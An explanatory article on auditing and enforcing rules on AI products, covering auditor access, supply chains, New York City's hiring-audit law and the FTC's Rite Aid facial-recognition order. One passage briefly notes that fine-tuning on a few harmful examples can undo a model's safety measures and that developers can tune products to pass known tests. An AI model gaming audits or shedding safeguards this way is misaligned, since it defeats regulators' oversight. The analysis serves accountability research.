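# Accountability and auditability of AI systems: how regulators enforce rules on AI products

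## What it takes to hold an AI product to a rule

Companies sell AI software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, reads medical scans and steers cars, and governments have begun to enforce rules on it. Some of these rules come from new laws about AI, and others from older laws on discrimination, privacy or product safety that also cover AI products. To enforce either kind, a regulator or a court has to find out what the product did, decide which company is responsible, and get the fault corrected. This is harder with AI than with most goods, mainly because an outsider cannot tell from a system's design how it will behave, and because the company can change the product the day after an inspection.

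### Audit, auditability and accountability

An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against a stated standard. The choice of standard can decide the result. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a program used in American criminal justice to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer, Northpointe, answered that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how an auditing tool later confirmed both claims, which were based on different definitions of fairness.

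Some researchers use "audit" more narrowly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for checks on a system's results, mostly after release, and uses "assurance" for checks that also cover how the organisation built and ran the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for both. The wider usage suits legal enforcement better because regulators ask about conduct as well as results.

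Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can establish what a system did and why, given its records, its stability and the access allowed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which means information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. Both help an auditor, but neither is strictly necessary. For example, a lender may be unable to say why its model gave one borrower a low score, but if it has kept every version, input and output, an auditor can still test whether the model treats groups of borrowers alike.

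*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter condition for agents, which are AI systems that carry out chains of actions on their own. Before the check starts, someone must have fixed the policy, the scope, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to get the records. If the records are not enough to decide, the verdict should be "undecidable". The authors outline a trial of their method with planted violations but have not run it.

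Accountability involves a body with power over the company. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European government that AI researchers have since borrowed from heavily, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or agency. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular body has to examine it. The forum does not have to impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and leave parliament to apply the pressure. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standard of judgement as a separate element and treats accountability as absent if any element is missing.

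A company can therefore be auditable without being accountable, if it keeps excellent logs that no authority has the right to demand. The reverse also happens, when a court has full power over a company but no way to reconstruct what its software did. Kim and colleagues observe that AI audits seldom lead to anyone being held to account, partly because auditors concentrate on the model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it.

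Auditors fall into three groups by their relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company checks itself. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, cites Amazon, which abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a contractor or customer checks the company. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, by reading its documents and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of requiring people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks the company's product, as ProPublica did when it tested COMPAS.

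People use these labels inconsistently. In ISO's international standard, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a second-party audit typically means a customer inspecting its supplier, whereas AI researchers usually mean an audit by a consultant the company has hired. Brundage and colleagues count some auditors paid by the audited company as third parties, but they want other sources of funding because an auditor may hope for repeat business. A buyer can learn little from a claim that a product has passed a "third-party audit" without knowing who paid for the audit and who may read the findings.

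### The six steps of enforcement

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the scholar Olsen's definition, in which accountability involves establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards to conduct and being able to impose sanctions. Enforcing a rule on a product also requires one step before these four and one after.

1. Detecting a problem. A complaint, a crash, a journalist's test or the company's own monitoring has to bring the fault to light. People on the receiving end of a decision often do not know that AI played a part in it. Companies may not be looking either: Trends Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their working systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies the figure was 9 per cent.

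2. Obtaining evidence. The authority needs records, or access to the system, before the company overwrites the relevant version. The law can stand in the way. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that California's privacy statute does not oblige a business to divulge trade secrets in its risk assessments.

3. Attributing responsibility. Several companies usually had a hand in the product, and the authority has to show which of them caused the fault or had the duty to prevent it.

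4. Deciding. The authority compares the facts with the rule. Cen and Alur liken this to a statistical test. The investigator starts from a presumption, for instance that a product treats two groups alike, and whoever attacks it must produce results too lopsided for chance to explain. The threshold is a choice between errors. At 5 per cent, about one compliant product in twenty fails by bad luck; a stricter threshold spares those products and lets more offending ones through.

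5. Imposing a remedy. This may be a fine, a correction, a withdrawal from sale or the deletion of a model. A fine by itself leaves the software as it was. Corrections to a live system tend to be patches, since, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, the time available usually rules out retraining the whole model.

6. Checking that it worked. Someone has to test the corrected product in use. A developer can train a model on the very examples in the complaint and leave the underlying fault in place, so repeating those examples proves little.

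### What an auditor can see

The evidence available at the second step depends on the access that the company grants or the law compels. The most common kind is black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees the outputs. Cen and Alur, who compare this to crash-testing a car, argue that every auditor should have at least this much access. It yields evidence about the particular system on sale, and the auditor can repeat the test cheaply, apply it to products of different design, and try out situations that have not yet arisen.

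*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) stresses how much testers miss when they can only query a system and observe its outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Testers also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the product to pass. The paper disagrees with Cen and Alur's less than the titles suggest, because Cen and Alur treat access to outputs as a minimum and concede that outputs reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which much of American law takes into account. Companies also have an interest in how much access auditors get. Google, lobbying on a draft of the EU AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access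 to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

Logs and documents can show what happened to a real person on a given day, which fresh tests cannot. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the records an investigator would want, covering who changed which setting, on which version of the model, with whose approval and for which client. The weakness of these records is that the company under investigation normally wrote them. A digital signature proves that nobody has altered a log since it was signed, but not that the log is complete, since the company could have deleted awkward entries before signing.

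Examining training data can show whether a group of people was missing or badly represented, and whether the developer used material it had no right to use. Researchers have found child-abuse content in widely used datasets this way. But examining the data cannot show how the finished system behaves, because developers can train many different models on the same data.

Source code and the training procedure show what the developer set the system to optimize. Around 2017, one formula in Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it. But the code and training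 procedure, too, do not determine how the finished system behaves.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. An auditor who has them can calculate which inputs are likely to make the model fail instead of guessing, and can train a copy further to bring out abilities that the developer suppressed but didn't remove. But the methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are imperfect, and the weights are only part of the product customers use. They don't include the filters around the model or the reasons for the developer's choices.

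To learn the reasons for a company's decisions, the auditor has to talk to staff. Interviews can reveal that nobody followed a written release checklist. But they depend on staff being candid, and employees cannot describe a project that the company has kept from them.

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on outputs, a limited set of documents and interviews with key staff. Brundage and colleagues put its cost at $300,000 to $600,000, but this estimate is very uncertain. Such an audit can catch glaring failures, but the auditor largely trusts the company's statements. An audit at the next level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor also interviews staff across several functions, reviews more internal records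 and checks that the model under test is the one in use. This is enough to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. Only the top two levels are meant to catch deception, and the researchers judged neither feasible in January 2026. This is awkward for enforcement because the companies a regulator most needs to investigate include some that it cannot safely assume are honest.

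### Who is in the supply chain

A typical AI product involves several parties. A model developer trains a general-purpose model. A product developer builds something on it, adding filters, databases and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. A deployer, such as a bank, a hospital or an employer, then uses the product on real cases. The last party is the affected person, who may never have chosen the product and may have no contract with the companies that built it. Other firms may host the model or adapt it for a client, and one company can fill several roles.

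Each party in this chain knows and controls only part of the system. The deployer knows who applied for the loan and where it set the cut-off, but may know nothing about the training data. The model developer may never learn that its model is used to score loans. Trends Research gives the example of a hospital that uses a decision-support tool built on another company's model. The hospital is a deployer, an integrator and in some respects a supplier, and when something goes wrong, each party can blame another. *Follow the Norm* (2026) lists this "problem of many hands" among the barriers to AI accountability, along with the habit of treating the AI itself as the responsible party. Software cannot pay a fine or appear before a regulator, so the actor in Bovens's sense has to be a company or a person.

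One response is to divide the duties in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of agents build logging into the system and that deployers configure it for their own use and protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them would keep the combined record coherent. Audits can also depend on one another, since according to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a company that builds on a leading model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

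### How a released product changes

Many changes to an AI product come without a new version number or an announcement, and an inspector who looks at only one component can miss them.

| Change | Who usually makes it | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data | Model or product developer | The interface, prompt and filters |
| Swapping the underlying model | Product developer, or its supplier | The product built around the model |
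| Editing the system prompt or a filter | Product developer, sometimes the deployer | The model's weights |
| Adding a feature, such as web search or memory | Product developer | The model's weights |
| Fine-tuning (further training) for one customer | The customer, or a firm it hires | Every other customer's version |
| New kinds of people or data | Nobody in particular | All of the software |

Small changes to an AI product can greatly affect its safety. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes in prompts, filters, tools or the rules that route users between models. They warn that relaxing a filter's threshold can materially change the likelihood of harm even when the model stays the same. Fine-tuning can have a more drastic effect, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid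 a language model's safety measures.

The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to police because there is no edit to find. Trends Research gives the example of a credit model trained on how people borrowed before the COVID pandemic. The model still works exactly as its developer built it, but its scores fit the economy less and less well.

In an invented example, a bank buys a loan-scoring tool from a vendor and approves every applicant who scores above a cut-off. In January an auditor finds that the bank approves 60 per cent of applicants in group A and 54 per cent in group B. The ratio is 0.90, and the standard in force requires at least 0.80, so the tool passes. In March the vendor retrains the tool, and the bank raises its cut-off because it is worried about defaults. Meanwhile, a new advertising campaign has brought in different applicants. The bank now approves 50 per cent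 of applicants in group A and 37 per cent in group B, a ratio of 0.74, which is below the standard. The January report is still correct about the version, cut-off and applicants it covered, but it is not evidence that the bank complies in March.

Suppose that a regulator now asks who is to blame. If the vendor has kept the old version and the bank has kept its applications, an investigator can rerun the March applicants and bring in the changes one at a time:

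| Version of the tool | Cut-off | Applicants | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| January | January | March | 59% | 52% | 0.88 |
| March | January | March | 57% | 48% | 0.84 |
| March | March | March | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |

Most of the fall comes from the bank's decision to change the cut-off, and a smaller part from the vendor's retraining. The split is not exact, because applying the changes in a different order could alter the shares. But a regulator can use the finding that the tool would have passed in March at the old cut-off. Without the old version, nobody could have made the comparison, and the bank and the vendor could have gone on blaming each other.

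Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion specify the version, configuration and use it covers, and lapse when any of these changes materially. They acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material. Legislators have still had to set a threshold. EU law uses the test of "substantial modification", and American medical regulators can approve some changes in advance.

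Ten cases follow, from a city's hiring law to the withdrawal of two leading models, and the same questions apply to each:

- What does the rule require, and of which company in the chain?
- How did the problem come to light?
- What evidence could the investigator get, and what stayed out of reach?
- Who had to answer for the product, and on what grounds?
- What did the authority or court order?
- Did anyone check that the remedy worked, and did it still hold once the product had changed?

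## New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law requires employers to disclose how a tool treats different groups of applicants, but not to choose a tool that treats those groups alike.

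### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation about a job applicant or an employee seeking promotion. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly in its final rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

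Suppose an employer choosing whom to interview gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, and a written test and a recruiter's opinion 30 per cent each. The law covers the software. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the test, the law no longer covers the software, even though it hasn't changed. Wright and colleagues point out that an applicant could encounter the same vendor's tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one of them. Nobody outside the companies could tell why the protection differed.

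An employer that uses a covered tool needs a bias audit less than a year old. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose its own auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved ones. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants and the results for each group. The summary must stay up until six months after the employer last uses the tool.

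At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, and so is every failure to give notice. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, though they note that the law is unclear on whether violations are also counted separately for each tool, applicant or job posting. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order compliance.

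All these duties fall on the employer. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, states that the vendor is not responsible for a bias audit of its tool, though it may arrange one. Wright and colleagues give two reasons for this choice: a city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere, and American employment law has traditionally dealt with employers' decisions about workers. (A later section covers the attempt to hold a vendor liable in court.) The drawback is that most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings.

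### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 200 men and 120 women, the selection rates are 20 per cent and 12 per cent. The impact ratio for women is 0.12/0.20 = 0.60. The auditor also calculates impact ratios for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

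American employment regulators have long compared figures like these with the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The tool in the example would have had to select 160 women to reach 0.80. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

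One weakness of the impact ratio is that it ignores the size of a group. In an example in the city's rule, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women who apply, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Partly for this reason, the city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as long as they report the group's numbers and explain the omission. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had left out a fifth of all ratios on this ground, mostly those for Indigenous groups. A small employer's audit may therefore contain no usable finding about the people least represented in its applicant pool.

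Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. According to the Department's guidance, the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.60 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer may still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination. The published figure could help a rejected applicant sue under those laws, so employers with worse results have more reason not to publish.

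Auditors use a different calculation for tools that score applicants instead of selecting them. They find the median score of the whole sample and compare the share of each group that scores above it. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women, the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off is 0.54. The law does not require anyone to calculate this second ratio. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

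While the city was drafting its rule, a comment in the City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* raised a more basic objection. It argued that the audit equates bias with a difference in results between groups and ignores validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they should. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless for hiring. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the conclusions people draw from the ratios than to the ratios themselves, which can still show where to look further.

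### How a correct audit can be uninformative

An auditor can follow the city's rule exactly and still produce a figure from which an applicant can learn almost nothing about the employer that posted it. One reason is that the rule lets several employers that use the same tool share one audit based on their combined data, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the shared audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

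Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool selects 200 men and 200 women at each of nine employers, and 200 men and 120 women at the tenth, as in the earlier example.

| Data in the audit | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth employer alone | 200 of 1,000 | 120 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| All ten employers | 2,000 of 10,000 | 1,920 of 10,000 | 0.96 |

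The tenth employer can lawfully post the 0.96 figure. Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website. They found it likely that the audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same underlying analyses.

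Another problem is that the ratios omit applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Many applicants decline to state these details, and the city forbids auditors to infer them, so auditors report only how many people they left out. Some applicants had missing data in 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered the rest.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and a further *x* applicants are of unknown background, the two extremes come from supposing that all *x* belong to the group and that the tool selected either none of them or all of them:

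s/(n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, and another 300 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio for women would be 0.90. If all 300 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 180/1,300, or 13.8 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 300 were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.85. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still high for figures that companies present as evidence of fairness.

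The rule also ties an audit to a date rather than a software version, so an employer can rely on it for the full year even if the vendor retrains the tool a month after the test. The rule does not require the vendor to announce the change or the employer to order a new test, and the published summaries need not include a version number. Gerchick and colleagues could not work out whether differences between the 2023 and 2024 audits of the same tool came from changes in the software, the applicants or the choice of data. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to reuse data from the period covered by the previous year's audits. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier result.

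Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and the city has set no standards for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Such an audit provides no information about the hiring tool. More broadly, as Cen and Alur observe, the city let auditors decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

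### The search for audits and the problem of "null compliance"

Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were obeying the law in its first months. They drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mainly of companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, along with leading internship providers. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched these employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

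Researchers found 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to applicants. Only 11 had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law, but the study does not support this. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence:

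- It does not use an automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has an audit and has chosen to keep it private.
- It sends the notice by email or post, which the law allows.
- It has posted the documents where the students could not find them.

Some of these are violations, but an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that have visibly complied but cannot calculate a violation rate, because they do not know how many employers the law covers. Of the 26 employers that replied to Consumer Reports, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

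Some evidence suggests that employers kept bad results private. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.80, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed by some of the same researchers for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 in two areas, though they could not determine why. This evidence is limited to interviews and one suggestive case, but it fits employers' incentives. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day instead of publishing evidence for a discrimination suit.

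The later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues is less favourable to the tools, with 53 per cent of its 116 audits including at least one ratio below 0.80. The two results are compatible, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.80 to be counted. But the larger collection does show that some employers published unfavourable numbers, so not all employers with such numbers concealed them.

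The study may not reflect how shops or warehouses use hiring tools, because employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see any notices sent only after someone applies.

### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

If outsiders cannot tell whether a company's silence is lawful, the Department has to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the Department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

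The Department relied mainly on complaints, but the system for making them barely worked. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of these calls never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.) The city's records did not list most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. The Department received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

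Even a working helpline would have had little to pass on. The Department asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type and to explain the suspected violation. Rejected applicants who received no notice will seldom know that the employer used a tool, so the violation that most needs reporting, failure to give notice, is the hardest for them to report.

The Department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. No court or tribunal has tested these findings, but the gap is too wide to attribute to differences of opinion, especially as the Department had not used its own workbook for such investigations or consulted the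 city's technology office.

The Department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore checked only employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had posted nothing, where the more serious violations would be.

The Department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point carries little weight because of how the Department had looked for non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, monitoring of the yearly audits, and more thorough investigations that could include interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints,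 to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller's auditors identified, though it did not rule out reviewing some of them.

Sources disagree on whether the Department could have enforced the law more actively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the Department rarely used it. The law's text supports the Comptroller's reading, since nothing in it requires a complaint before the Department can bring a case. The Department's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing for companies, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

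The Department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city has given him more money and staff and a new division for research and data analysis. In November 2026 WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. The Comptroller described such actions as rare and criticised the Department for not checking afterwards that employers had fixed the problem. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public in 2026, though a small penalty or a private settlement could easily have gone unreported.

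### What the law has achieved

The law did create a public record where there had been none. By November 2024 it included audits by 11 organisations of tools from 22 vendors. The law also gave auditors a common calculation and a reason to improve on it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their auditing firm, Eticas, studied the published audits and built software to run the required tests. Some of the strongest criticism of the law relies on data it made public. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how far missing data might distort the ratios only because the city makes auditors report how many applicants they left out.

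There is much less evidence that the law has helped applicants. Its designers expected job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push vendors to improve. But trained students often failed to find the audits within half an hour, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use them. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because the published audits come from an unknown fraction of the employers it covers. A later law, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

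Illinois has a more direct rule. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). This provides a standard that New York City's law lacks, since the city sets no pass mark for audits, but a regulator still has to find out which employers use such tools. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register a compliant audit with New York City before using a covered tool, and that the city keep every audit in one public archive, with version numbers. This would stop employers from quietly replacing an old audit and make a lapsed one easy to spot. Employers that consider their tools exempt would still have nothing to register, so to end null compliance the city would also have to make them declare those tools and give reasons that an inspector could check.

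## The order against Rite Aid over facial recognition

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. It sued under a general ban on unfair business practices rather than a law specific to the technology. Rite Aid settled by agreeing not to use facial recognition for five years. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court has tested them. The company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the claims about facial recognition and had used the system in a limited number of stores, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023).

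### How the false matches arose

Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face-matching software from two outside vendors to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), the company built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people from sources such as security-camera stills and phone photographs. Cameras captured the faces of people entering a store, and the software scored how closely each face resembled those on the list. When a score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

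A long watchlist produces false alerts even when the software is quite accurate. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in ten million, and the list has 20,000 entries. Each innocent visitor then has a 0.2 per cent chance of setting off an alert, and a store with 1,000 visitors a day gets about two false alerts daily. Rite Aid nevertheless trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the pictures broke the company's own rules because they were blurred, badly lit or taken at an angle. One vendor had warned that a poor picture made an entry useless.

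Rite Aid kept no count of false matches, so the FTC looked for them in the times and places of the alerts. Between December 2019 and July 2020 the system sent over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. Over 2,000 came so soon after an alert for the same person in a distant city that one individual could not plausibly have caused both. In May 2020 employees at a Bronx store added a picture that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. These figures show that false matches were common, but they do not give an error rate, because some suspects travel and a false match with someone from the same neighbourhood would not stand out.

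### Missing tests and the people harmed

Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for evidence that its product was accurate. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company ran a pilot without measuring false alerts, expanded to more stores, and later switched to the second vendor without testing that product either. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

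The second vendor's product let employees record whether a match was correct, but they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. Rite Aid told staff to check a person's identity by calling out the name on the watchlist, but most entries had no name. Human review might have caught many of the errors, but it therefore depended on employees comparing two photographs, which they had little or no training to do.

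Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of family members and stopped them from buying medicine. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Rite Aid had never measured errors by race or sex, so the FTC used the confidence scores as a proxy. Low scores, which more often meant a false match, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and for watchlist entries with typically female names. This is reasonable evidence of unequal harm, though weaker than a test on faces of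 known identity.

Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or the press. Some customers complained to the company anyway. According to the FTC, Rite Aid stopped using the system only when it learned that press coverage was imminent.

### Why the buyer had to answer

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in any trade. To count as unfair, a practice must do consumers substantial injury, or be likely to. They must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and any benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had used facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Customers could hardly avoid the system because they did not know about it. The FTC did not have to prove that Rite Aid meant to discriminate or that facial recognition is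 unlawful in itself.

This theory fits a deployer like Rite Aid because the company had compiled the watchlist, helped set the threshold, written the instructions and trained the staff. The FTC did not sue the vendors, and it cited their disclaimers as evidence that Rite Aid had reason to check the product. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) linked the case to the FTC's policy statement on biometric information, issued in May 2023. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system by then, so the case rested on the older general duty.

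Rite Aid was already under a 2010 FTC order that required it to protect personal information and hire an outside assessor every two years. Assessors told the company by January 2020 that it was not consistently rechecking its vendors' security, and it still had not fixed the problem when they told it again by January 2022.

### The terms of the order

A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy and paid no fine. Most of the terms last 20 years.

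The first clause bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online stores for five years, directly or through another company. The second gives it 45 days to delete the photographs and videos connected with the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

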